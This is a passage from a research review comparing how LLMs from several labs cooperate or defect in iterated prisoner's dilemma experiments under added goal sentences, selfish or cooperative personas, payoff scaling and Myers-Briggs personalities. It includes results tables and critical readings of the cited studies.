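|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-Stay Lose-Shift, roughly |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim Trigger |
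| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Win-Stay Lose-Shift and Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous Tit-for-Tat, roughly |

The models agree completely after mutual cooperation and almost completely after being exploited. They differ most after defecting themselves. If the other agent cooperated in that round, Claude and Llama go back to cooperating, Gemini and GPT-4o keep defecting, and GPT-5 is split.

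The counts are more reliable than the strategy names. Pal and colleagues say that they rounded entries at 0.5 but applied the rule flexibly. Gemini cooperated 21 times out of 50 after mutual defection, which they label Win-Stay Lose-Shift here but Grim Trigger in a later experiment. The name Generous Tit-for-Tat also fits Llama imperfectly, because that strategy forgives a defection with the same probability whatever the player's own last move was, and Llama forgave 13 times in one case and 28 times in the other.

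Pal and colleagues then checked whether each vector is in Nash equilibrium with a copy of itself. In a game that never ends, all five are, but if the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's are.

In Claude's case, Forgiver alternates between cooperating and defecting against an opponent that always defects, so the opponent earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first. If the game continues with probability δ, the defector expects (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²) in total, while a cooperator expects 3/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ²) gives 5 + δ against 3 + 3δ, so the defector's total is larger for any δ below 1.

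### The nine sentences

Each sentence went into the prompt just before the description of the current round. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50 in round 1, then after CC, CD, DC and DD, in that order.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 50, 0, 50, 50 | 41, 50, 0, 1, 21 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 27, 50 | 50, 50, 13, 49, 28 |
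| "Try to get more points than the other agent" | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 1 |
| "Exploit the other agent …" | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 7, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 11, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| "Maximize your own number of points" | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 15, 0, 0, 0 | 50, 50, 0, 16, 38 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 |
| "Think about winning" | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 9, 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 49, 50, 0, 7, 19 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 |
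| "Play like a pro" | 50, 50, 0, 5, 50 | 42, 50, 0, 9, 16 | 49, 50, 0, 0, 6 | 50, 50, 0, 18, 49 | 50, 50, 0, 0, 0 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 2, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 30, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 4, 50, 50 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare" | 50, 50, 0, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 40, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 26, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 0, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 0, 41, 50 |
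| "Think about fair outcomes" | 50, 50, 0, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 48, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 3, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 1, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 0, 49, 50 |
| "Be a saint" | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50, 50, 0, 49, 50 |

**"Try to get more points than the other agent."** Four models switch to Always Defect or come within one trial of it. This fits the goal, because a player who always defects can never score less than its opponent. Llama plays Grim Trigger, which only ties with a cooperative opponent.

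When the goal is "Exploit the other agent as much as possible," all five models end up playing Always Defect. The only cooperation left is in the first round, where GPT-5 cooperates 7 times and Llama 11 times.

When the prompt adds **"Maximize your own number of points,"** Claude always defects, and Gemini and GPT-4o come close to doing so. Llama plays Grim Trigger, and GPT-5 plays a loose version of Win-Stay Lose-Shift that starts out cooperative. The added sentence gives the models almost no new information, because the baseline prompt already says that the final reward is the total number of points over all rounds. Yet without it, Claude cooperated in four of the five situations.

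**"Think about winning."** The models split much as they did under the previous goal, although GPT-5 forgives less. Pal and colleagues call GPT-5's play a version of Win-Stay Lose-Shift in their text and approximately Grim Trigger in a table. The table's label is closer, since GPT-5 gave 7 cooperative answers after DC and 19 after DD.

When the prompt is "Play like a pro", Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 change little. Claude moves to Win-Stay Lose-Shift, because it now keeps exploiting a cooperative opponent in 45 of 50 trials. Llama loses all its generosity and plays Grim Trigger.

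When the prompt is "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit," Claude and GPT-4o cooperate unconditionally. The others cooperate in every situation except after being exploited, when GPT-5 forgives 30 times, Llama four times and Gemini twice.

**"Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare."** Almost all the difference between the models is again in that one situation. Gemini forgives 40 times, GPT-4o 26 times and the other three never. Claude's vector is the same as its baseline.

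With the instruction "Think about fair outcomes," Claude's vector again doesn't change, and those of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama end up within a few trials of it. Gemini forgives 48 times.

**"Be a saint."** Four models cooperate in every trial. Llama still retaliates every time the other agent exploits it.

### Instructions that settle the move

The simplest reading of these results is that some instructions settle which move to play, while others leave the model to work it out. A player exploits the other agent by defecting, so a model that follows "Exploit the other agent" has little left to decide. "Maximize your own number of points" sets a goal, and the best way to reach it depends on the opponent. Always Defect is the best reply to Always Cooperate, but in a long game against Grim Trigger it loses most of the available points. The prompt doesn't describe the opponent, so each model has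 to supply its own strategy, and three different ones appear.

The altruistic sentences support this reading, because they suggest that a sentence can be vague about one situation without being vague about the others. Under all four, every model cooperates in all 50 trials in the first round, after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection. After exploiting the other agent, the models cooperate nearly every time, and the lowest count is Llama's 41. They disagree widely only after being exploited, when the counts range from 0 to 50.

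This makes sense if each sentence determines what a model should do in only some situations. "Do not exploit" plainly covers how a model should treat a cooperative partner, but not how it should treat one who has just exploited it. Defecting in reply could be fair punishment or more exploitation. The distinction between dictating and interpreting therefore works better when applied to each entry of the vector.

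Two results fit less well. "Be a saint" names no move, yet it produces nearly as much agreement as "Exploit the other agent", probably because people strongly associate saints with turning the other cheek. "Try to get more points than the other agent" comes close to dictating defection, yet Llama starts by cooperating in all 50 trials. It's also easy to sort sentences into the two classes after seeing the results. It would be a stronger test to have people predict the right move in each situation from the sentence alone, before any model plays, and then check whether models disagree where the people do.

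The models' differences in forgiveness also change from one sentence to the next. After being exploited, Gemini is the least forgiving of the five under "do not exploit" and the most forgiving under "fair outcomes". Llama is the only model that ever forgives exploitation at baseline, but it does so only 4 times in 200 trials under the altruistic sentences. An experimenter who tested only one of these sentences could get almost any ranking of the models by forgiveness.

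These results also provide little information about developers, since three of the labs are represented by one model each and OpenAI's two models play differently. Under "Maximize your own number of points", GPT-4o plays like Claude and Gemini, while GPT-5 begins by cooperating, as Llama does.

### Which interpretation earned more points

Pal and colleagues calculated how the vectors would score against each other. A pair of vectors fixes the probability of each outcome in the first round, v, and the probability of moving from each outcome to each possible next one, a four-by-four matrix M. If the game ends with probability w after each round, the expected points per round are

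w · v · (I − (1−w)M)⁻¹ · g,

where I is the identity matrix and g lists the points for the four outcomes (3, 0, 5, 1). The inverse adds up all the future rounds, each weighted by the chance that the game gets that far. For the goal sentences, the researchers set w at 1%.

Under "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o always or nearly always defected, and they earned the least. Each model's points per round, summed over all five strategies including a copy of itself, came to 8.97 for Llama, 7.69 for GPT-5 and 6.78 for each of the three defectors. The defectors earned only 1 per round against one another. Llama earned 3 against GPT-5 and against its own copy, and lost only the opening round to each defector.

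GPT-5 ranks second only if the game against its copy counts. Without that game, it drops to 4.69, behind the defectors at 5.78, while Llama stays first at 5.97. GPT-5 often tries cooperating again after mutual defection, so each defector earned 2.74 per round against it while GPT-5 earned 0.56. Grim Trigger therefore served the stated goal best in this group, but it only narrowly beat Always Defect and might not have done so with more defectors.

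Pal and colleagues also ran tournaments for 15 prompts that contained no competitive or altruistic goal. They report that Claude won 12 of them and never finished below third, and they conclude that Forgiver succeeds among language models. The payoff tables in their supplement don't support this, since Claude is first or tied for first in seven of the 15 and last in two. In the baseline tournament, GPT-5 beat Claude by 0.0001 points in a total of nearly 15. Almost every pair cooperated throughout, so the ranking depended on how each strategy responded to Gemini's occasional opening defections.

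### Changing the game instead of the goal

A model that can follow the instruction "maximise your points" should also play differently when the game changes. Pal and colleagues tested this with four changes to the game and no added goal. They stated a probability of ending after each round, from 1% to 50%. They raised the temptation to defect by increasing x in a game where mutual cooperation gave each player 10 points, mutual defection gave each x, and a lone defector got 10 + x while the victim got 0. They also described a game with a single round, and had the models play ten-round games with an announced end.

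| Model | Higher chance of ending | Rising temptation | Single round | Announced last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No change | No change up to x = 9 | Defects | Cooperates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperates less in round 1 | Cooperates less in round 1 | Cooperates 8 times in 50 | Cooperates |
| GPT-4o | No clear trend | Rarely cooperates after DD from x = 2 | Defects | Cooperates |
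| GPT-5 | Cooperates less after DC and DD | Cooperates less after DC and DD | Defects | Defects |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No change | Changes without a clear trend | Cooperates | Cooperates |

GPT-5 adapts most consistently and is the only model that defects in the announced last round. Claude and GPT-4o always defect when the prompt describes a single round, yet they cooperate in round 10 of 10, where the incentives are the same. Not all later models fail this way, since Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the final round of Affonso's games.

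Claude's lack of response to temptation is a weakness when x is above 5. An opponent that always defects against Forgiver now alternates between 10 + x and x, for an average of 5 + x, which is then more than the 10 points for mutual cooperation. Claude still gave the same answers at x = 9 as at x = 1.

Llama's vector is nearly the same at every stated ending probability, but it differs from the baseline vector. After exploiting the other agent, Llama cooperated 49 times out of 50 at baseline, but never when the prompt stated an ending probability, even one of 1%. So adding a factual sentence about the game affected Llama about as much as adding "Play like a pro".

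The ending-probability results for Gemini and GPT-4o are less reliable than the others because the supplement lists two different sets of counts for the same experiment. At an ending probability of 1%, GPT-4o cooperates after mutual defection 17 times in one table and 41 times in another. The tables agree on the main trend for Gemini, a fall in first-round cooperation as the ending probability rises, but they disagree on the size of the fall.

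The two parts of the study suggest that following a goal and adapting to incentives are separate abilities. Claude hardly responded to changes in the ending probability or the payoffs, but each of the four competitive sentences made it defect in all 250 trials. GPT-5 responded to these changes, but still opened with cooperation when told to maximise its points. Five models are too few to say whether there is a general trade-off between the two abilities.

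### Goals in other comparisons between labs

Few other studies compare a stated goal with a baseline in models from several labs. More often, researchers put the goal in the standard prompt, so every model gets it in every run. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tests Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen models and tells each to maximise its total points over 100 rounds. Because every run includes this instruction, the study can't separate its effect from the models' own tendencies.

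The exact wording of such a line may matter a great deal. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the standard prompt tells the model that there is a 99% chance of another round and that the other player will see its current move and may react to it. It then sets the goal as total payoff "in the long run rather than only the current-round payoff". Pal and colleagues' "Maximize your own number of points" has no such explanation. The longer version gives the model part of the strategic reasoning, so two papers could both report telling models to maximise points even though their instructions were quite different.

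Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments may be an example. Their prompt also told the models to maximise their score, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash still cooperated in more than 80% of rounds when the ending probability was 10%. In Pal and colleagues' study, the larger models from the same two labs nearly always defected when given a similar sentence. The two studies used different models, but Payne and Alloui-Cros's prompt was also much more detailed.

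*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) varies the goal. Its open-weight models write strategies as Python programs, which then play games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers start a population of agents with cooperative, deceptive or payoff-maximising objectives and follow how the mix evolves. This shows which objectives survive in competition, but not whether models from different labs interpret the same objective alike.

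*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which puts game-theoretic choices into realistic scenarios, also found that one change of prompt can affect models unequally. Adding explicit payoff numbers to the scenarios lowered the share of choices that were best for the players jointly by 10.6 percentage points on average across 14 models. The share fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open-weight models. It barely changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, and it rose for Grok 4.1 Fast. Payoff numbers aren't a goal, but some models seem to have inferred from them what kind of problem they were facing. Google's two models also reacted differently from each other, as OpenAI's did in Pal and colleagues' study.

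Claude Sonnet 4 defected every time it was told to think about winning, which conflicts with an earlier result. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), which covers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, concludes that Claude stays prosocial even under selfish framing, while GPT-4o follows its instructions closely. That study used an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its prompts assigned a personality instead of a goal. Either difference could explain the conflict.

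## Telling a model that it is cooperative or selfish

In experiments with GPT-3.5, the model mostly behaved as expected, cooperating more when told it was cooperative than when told it was selfish. In a more recent experiment with models from five labs, two of the models cooperated more when told they were selfish, whatever the size of the payoffs, and all five did so when the payoffs were very small.

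### Five roles for GPT-3.5

Phelps and Russell (2025; first posted 2023), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave GPT-3.5 one of five roles before it played: altruistic, cooperative, selfish, competitive or a control. Each role had three versions, so that the results wouldn't depend on one description. The selfish versions described a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician. The control versions were "You are a helpful assistant", a line about taking part in a psychology experiment, and no text at all.

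The researchers combined each of the 15 texts with 30 random sets of surface details, such as the names of the moves, their order and whether the prompt was in capitals, to create 450 "participants". Each one played six-round games against four scripts: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, Tit-for-Tat, and a version of Tit-for-Tat that opened by defecting. A lone defector earned $7 and the other player nothing, while mutual cooperation paid $5 each and mutual defection $3. With three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, two temperatures and three repeats, there were 32,400 games. The participants also played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give another.

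| Role | Cooperation rate, prisoner's dilemma | Share given away, dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% |
| Control | 56% | 18% |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% |

As most people would guess, models cooperated most under the cooperative persona and least under the selfish one. The difference between these two cooperation rates, called the persona effect, was 0.21. Compared with the control, the selfish persona lowered cooperation by 15 percentage points, while the cooperative persona raised it by 6. These averages leave out about 10% of the games because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer. This happened in 15% of the control games but only 4% of the games with the cooperative persona.

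Of the ten hypotheses Phelps and Russell tested, the data supported three, partly supported four and contradicted three. One of the contradicted hypotheses was that the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would play alike. Given the same altruistic role, the November 2023 version cooperated at least 75% of the time whatever its opponent did, while the two earlier versions cooperated much less with defectors. Phelps and Russell say that the versions differ mainly in how much post-training with human feedback they received.

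They also expected the cooperative role to produce more cooperation with a Tit-for-Tat player that opened by defecting than with a script that always defected, but they found no significant difference. They predicted that selfish players would cooperate as little as possible with everyone. But in the selfish role, the two earlier versions cooperated more with cooperative scripts than with defecting ones, and all three versions cooperated more than they did in the competitive role.

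The prediction about selfish players may have misjudged what selfishness implies, rather than how GPT-3.5 behaves. Against Tit-for-Tat, a player who defects in all six rounds earns $22, while one who cooperates five times and then defects earns $32. Phelps and Russell had conjectured that selfish players would sometimes cooperate to win trust and then exploit it. There was a hint of this in the June 2023 version, whose odds of cooperating under the selfish role were about 1.6 times as high against Tit-for-Tat as against the script that always cooperated and so never punished defection. "You are selfish" therefore doesn't settle which move to play, just as "Maximize your own number of points" didn't for the models that Pal and colleagues tested.

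### FAIRGAME and its two personalities

Phelps and Russell tested models from only one lab. FAIRGAME (Framework for AI Agents Bias Recognition using Game Theory), which Alessio Buscemi and colleagues published in 2025, is software for running the same game with many models. The experimenter writes a file that sets the payoffs, moves, number of rounds, model, language and each player's personality. In every round, the software prompts each player with these settings and the history of play, then records the moves and payoffs. By default, each player is either cooperative or selfish, so a pair can be both cooperative, both selfish or mixed.

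*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, posted in December 2025, extends FAIRGAME. In one experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in English and Vietnamese, with the payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. In Vietnamese, pairs of GPT-4o or Mistral players both assigned the cooperative personality strongly favoured defection.

The same three models also played a public goods game, in which three players each choose whether to contribute 10 units to a pool, which is multiplied and shared equally. Under the selfish personality, Claude contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral about 1% and GPT-4o never. The claim that Claude stays prosocial under selfish framing is based on this 2%, which comes from roughly eight runs per condition. That isn't strong evidence against the later finding that Claude Sonnet 4 defects when told to win.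 Under the cooperative personality, the models contributed more, but GPT-4o contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese.

The researchers then trained a neural network on simulated games to recognise the strategies Always Cooperate, Always Defect, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay Lose-Shift, and used it to label prisoner's dilemma games played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They kept only labels to which the network gave a probability above 90%. The most common label was Win-Stay Lose-Shift for Llama (46.5%) and GPT-4o (34.1%), Always Cooperate for Claude (31.7%) and Tit-for-Tat for Mistral (29.9%).

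These shares are broken down by model and language but not by personality, so they can't show whether a selfish persona changes a model's strategy or only how often it cooperates. The paper also contradicts itself. Its conclusion describes Llama as often defecting unconditionally, and its appendix reports the most unconditional defection in English, whereas the main results report the most in Arabic.

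### Two sentences, five models and ten sizes of payoff

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with the same framework. It tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20, each playing only against a copy of itself. Every player's prompt contained either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish", translated where necessary, and did not include the other player's persona.

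The prompt describes a criminal interrogation played over ten rounds, with two moves, Option A and Option B. In English, it instructs the player to minimise its total penalty. Each cell below gives the player's own penalty first and the other player's second, so lower numbers are better.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose A** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **You choose B** | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

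Option A gives you a lower penalty whatever the other player does, so it is defection. Option B is cooperation, because two players who both choose B get a penalty of 2 each, instead of the 6 each they get if both choose A.

Han and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by each of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this shouldn't change how players act. The Grim Trigger threshold for δ, for instance, is one difference between payoffs divided by another, so the multiplier cancels out. But this prediction assumes that players care only about the penalties, and the prompt also contains a story and a persona, which don't scale with them.

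They ran every combination of model, multiplier, language (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic) and persona pairing ten times, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 moves. All models ran at a temperature of 1.0. Every player had a persona and a goal, so there is no baseline for judging whether the personas made the models more alike.

### The persona effect in each model

The next table separates the two smallest multipliers (0.01 and 0.1), for which no penalty in the prompt is above 1, from the eight larger ones. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, given that half the players had each persona.

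| Model | Persona effect, small penalties | Persona effect, larger penalties | Cooperation when "cooperative", larger penalties | Cooperation when "selfish", larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.222 | +0.207 | 52% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −0.456 | +0.224 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −0.135 | +0.018 | 64% | 63% |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.441 | −0.303 | 65% | 95% |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.911 | −0.679 | 8% | 76% |

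With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini responded much as GPT-3.5 had, with a persona effect of about 0.2. The persona made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 Nano, and the 95% interval for its effect includes zero. Grok and Qwen cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, at all ten multipliers.

Models can also respond similarly to personas but play differently. Changing the persona had about the same effect on Claude and Gemini, but Gemini cooperated more often when told it was selfish (64%) than Claude did when told it was cooperative (52%). The five models' cooperation rates ranged from 8% to 86% under "You are cooperative." and from 32% to 95% under "You are selfish".

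When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona. Between multipliers of 0.1 and 0.25, Claude's persona effect rose abruptly from −0.232 to +0.206 and Gemini's from −0.578 to +0.122. Both stayed positive at every larger multiplier.

Han and colleagues also ran a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with identical prompts. Its persona effect was +0.577 with small penalties and +0.680 with larger ones, and it was positive at every multiplier. They put this model in the appendix because Google offered it only as a preview that outsiders might not be able to use later, and they say the results played no part in that decision. If they had counted it with the others, the finding they report for "all five models" would have held for five of six, and the exception comes from the same developer as one of those five.

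### What penalty size and language did to cooperation

Averaged over the two personas, each model's cooperation rate varied with the multiplier, by 8 percentage points for Claude, 10 for Qwen, 19 for Gemini and 24 for GPT. Grok's rose from 27% at the smallest multiplier to 91% at a multiplier of 2. The rates often moved in different directions, so the average over all five models varied by only 15 points.

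Language also affected models differently. Claude cooperated least in Vietnamese at every multiplier and most in Chinese at the majority of them, while GPT usually cooperated most in English. Grok's cooperation rate in English went from 14% to 100% as the penalties grew, the widest range for any model in any language.

To compare these influences, Han and colleagues averaged the cooperation rate for each of the 250 combinations of model, language and multiplier, then split the variance in those averages among the three factors.

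| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Model | 45.4% |
| Model and multiplier in combination | 17.9% |
| Model and language in combination | 17.0% |
| Multiplier alone | 5.8% |
| Language and multiplier in combination | 3.6% |
| Language alone | 1.5% |
| Remainder | 8.7% |

The two rows that combine the model with the multiplier or the language measure how much the effects of the multiplier and the language depend on the model. At 17.9% and 17.0%, they are much larger than the effects of the multiplier or the language alone. The effect of the multiplier alone is no longer statistically significant once Grok is removed.

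The first row doesn't show that the lab matters more than the prompt. Each lab has only one model here, so the analysis can't separate differences between labs from differences between individual models. It also leaves out the persona, because each of the 250 averages combines cooperative and selfish players. Claude and Qwen look almost the same by this measure, at 41.5% and 43.5% overall. But Qwen's figure is the average of 7% when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish, and 60% of its games consisted of ten identical moves, compared with 9% of Claude's.

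The strategy labels have a similar problem. Han and colleagues used an improved version of the earlier classifier and found that about 95% of the games it labelled Tit-for-Tat, and 97% of those it labelled Win-Stay Lose-Shift, did not exactly match any of the four strategies. The earlier study's figure of 46.5% for Llama may therefore mean only that Llama's play was closer to Win-Stay Lose-Shift than to the other three strategies.

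### Why would a selfish persona raise cooperation?

Han and colleagues don't claim to know. Their experiment wasn't designed to separate the possible causes, and most of them remain untested.

They think the likeliest explanation for Qwen and Grok is the interrogation story. A cooperative suspect is usually one who helps the police, so a model told that it is cooperative might choose Option A and betray its partner. This is untested, and it explains only half of the pattern. A selfish suspect has no obvious reason to choose Option B, which always brings a higher penalty, yet Qwen chose it 80% of the time when told it was selfish. The story is also the same at every multiplier, so it can't by itself explain why Claude and Gemini reversed only when the penalties were small. It might help explain this if the story affects the models' choices more when the penalties are tiny.

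**Stating payoffs as penalties** could explain both halves. If a model ignores the word "penalty" and treats the numbers in the table as points to collect, option B earns more whatever the other player does (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0). Two players who both choose A get 6 each, compared with 2 each if both choose B. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the two moves have swapped roles. A selfish model would choose B and be recorded as cooperating, while a cooperative model would choose A and be recorded as defecting.

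Nobody has tested this explanation by giving these models the same personas with the payoffs stated as gains, but some evidence points towards it. The December 2025 study suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku may have been maximising its penalties in Vietnamese when the multiplier was 0.1. In the public goods game and in Phelps and Russell's experiments, where the payoffs were gains, the personas worked in the expected direction, although the models and games were different. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed no reversal with the same penalties, so the wording alone can't be enough to cause one. Misreading also doesn't explain why Grok usually chose B under both personas when the penalties were larger.

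### Does the reversal hold in English?

The Arabic and Chinese prompts make such a misreading more likely, because they describe the numbers as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues kept this flaw so that their prompts would match FAIRGAME's published ones. If it caused the reversals, the reversals should disappear with the English prompts.

The appendix on personas gives the persona effect at each multiplier for all five languages together, and a separate table gives cooperation rates by language. Together, they set limits on the effect in English. Half the players had each persona, so if a model cooperated 40% of the time in some language, its persona effect there can be at most 0.80 in either direction, which would mean 80% cooperation under one persona and none under the other.

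At a multiplier of 1, for example, Qwen's persona effect averaged −0.702 across the five languages, for a total of −3.51. Its cooperation rates were 37% in French, 45% in Vietnamese, 43% in Chinese and 40% in Arabic, so the effects in those languages can be no lower than −0.74, −0.90, −0.86 and −0.80, which add up to −3.30. The English effect must therefore be −0.21 or lower, and could be much lower.

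By the same calculation, Qwen's English effect at a multiplier of 0.1 was −0.95 or lower, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's was −0.51 or lower. So the reversal occurs in English for both models, at least at some multipliers. At a multiplier of 1, Qwen's average effect in the three languages other than Arabic and Chinese was −0.62 or lower, so the faulty goal sentence can't be the main cause of Qwen's reversal.

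Grok, by contrast, cooperated in essentially every round in English and French at multipliers of 10 and 1,000, so the persona can't have made any difference there. Its rates in Vietnamese were 100% and 98%. Its average persona effects at these multipliers, −0.206 and −0.234, come almost entirely from Chinese and Arabic, the two languages with the contradictory instruction. At a multiplier of 100, the other three languages must contribute too, but the published figures don't establish a reversal in English for Grok at any multiplier, or for Claude or GPT even with small penalties.

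### Small numbers, partners and small models

Han and colleagues tested one possible reason why small numbers matter. A model may split decimals such as 0.06 into tokens differently from whole numbers, or it may have seen them less often in training. When the researchers wrote the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation changed by about 1 point or less. Changing the multiplier from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places throughout, changed cooperation by about 10 points. These results make a simple formatting effect less likely, but the test covers one model and measures overall cooperation, not the persona effect.

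**The partner's reaction** is a possible cause because each model played a copy of itself. After the first round, a selfish player's moves depend partly on how its partner responded to its earlier ones, and the published persona effects are averages over all ten rounds. Han and colleagues don't report the persona effect for first moves alone, when there is nothing to react to, so this explanation is untested, but anyone could calculate that effect from the game transcripts they released. Their other results make it unlikely that the partner's reaction explains reversals as large as Qwen's. All five models' next moves depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's, and for four of the five, changing the multiplier affected the first move more than the later ones.

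It's also possible that small models handle personas poorly, since Haiku, Nano and Flash-Lite are their developers' smaller lines. Han and colleagues can't test this because they didn't run the larger models from the same families. Size alone is a poor explanation, because Qwen3 235B isn't particularly small and had the largest reversal, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had none.

The lack of reasoning may matter more. The models produced about two output tokens per move, enough to name an option but not to work through a table of penalties, and the version of Grok used doesn't reason before answering. It is also untested whether the reversals would persist if the models could reason before choosing.

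Han and colleagues finally suggest that the developer's post-training causes the reversal, since Grok and Qwen reversed at every multiplier. But at a multiplier of 0.1, the selfish persona raised cooperation by 58 points in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and lowered it by 60 points in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If post-training is the cause, it must have differed a great deal between these two models from the same lab.

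## Personality descriptions and instructions to play as a human

"You are selfish" names one disposition. Longer personas usually describe a whole person, and the model has to infer how that person would play.

Some researchers describe the player's personality using the Big Five, which psychologists commonly use to rate people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Others use the sixteen Myers-Briggs types, which combine four either/or choices: whether someone recharges in company or alone (Extraversion or Introversion), notices facts or patterns (Sensing or Intuition), decides by logic or by people's feelings (Thinking or Feeling), and prefers an organised or a spontaneous life (Judging or Perceiving). Some prompts give the player a backstory with a name, an age, a job and some history. Others just tell the model to play as a human, sometimes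 one who is bad at calculating.

### Sixteen Myers-Briggs types

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, wrote a short description of each Myers-Briggs type. An ENTJ, for example, is described as a natural leader who pursues success and dislikes weakness. Qiu preferred Myers-Briggs to the Big Five because either/or categories are easier to put into a prompt than ratings on a scale. The prompt also gave the opponent's type. Every type played every type, including its own, making 136 pairings. Each pairing played ten games of 20 rounds with the usual payoffs. The main experiment used Llama 3.2 3B, one of Meta's smallest models.

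Thinking types cooperated in 21.7% of rounds and Feeling types in 76.4%. All eight Feeling types ranked above all eight Thinking types. Introverts cooperated slightly more than extraverts (51.8% against 46.2%). The other two letters made no significant difference.

The wording might explain part of the gap, because three of the eight Feeling descriptions include "Value harmony and cooperation" and the prompt calls the moves COOPERATE and DEFECT. But the types differed slightly more when Qiu reduced each description to the type's name. The model seems to have learned stereotypes of the types from its training text, and the name alone can evoke them.

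The personas seem to have affected how often Llama cooperated more than they affected how it responded to its opponent. When Qiu removed the record of earlier rounds from the prompt, average cooperation was 49.3%, compared with 49.0% when the record was included. A player can't retaliate or forgive without knowing what the other player did, so if Llama had been doing much of either, removing the record would probably have changed the average.

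Qiu also ran Llama with no personality and no information about the opponent's type, and it cooperated in only 7.4% of rounds. So both kinds of persona raised cooperation, even the Thinking types that Qiu describes as exploitative. This comparison separates the persona's effect from Llama's own tendencies, but imperfectly, because the run also removed the opponent's type.

### Whether some models exaggerate the types

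In an appendix, Qiu repeated the pairings with Google's Gemma 3 4B and a Qwen 2.5 model from Alibaba with about a billion parameters. Averaged over all the types, Llama cooperated in 49.0% of rounds, Gemma in 29.9% and Qwen in 27.8%. Qiu concludes that Gemma pushes the types to extremes, while Qwen plays them more alike.

Switching from Thinking to Feeling personas raised cooperation by almost the same amount in Gemma and Llama. Gemma cooperated in 2.1% of rounds with Thinking personas and 57.8% with Feeling personas, a gap of 55.7 percentage points, while Llama's gap was 54.7 points. Gemma looks more extreme because it cooperated 19 or 20 points less than Llama under both kinds of persona, so it almost never cooperated with a Thinking persona. Qwen seems to differ from both, because its gap was smaller, though still statistically significant.

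Which personality earned more also depended on the model. Thinking types outscored Feeling types with Llama (45.5 points to 41.2 over 20 rounds) and Qwen, but scored lower with Gemma (31.5 to 35.5). Qiu suggests that Gemma's Feeling types earned a lot when playing one another and retaliated against Thinking types, who therefore had little to exploit.

Qiu reports a run without personas only for Llama, so the appendix can't show whether the personas made the three models more or less alike. The appendix again includes only one model from each lab.

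### Twenty characters in a split-or-steal game

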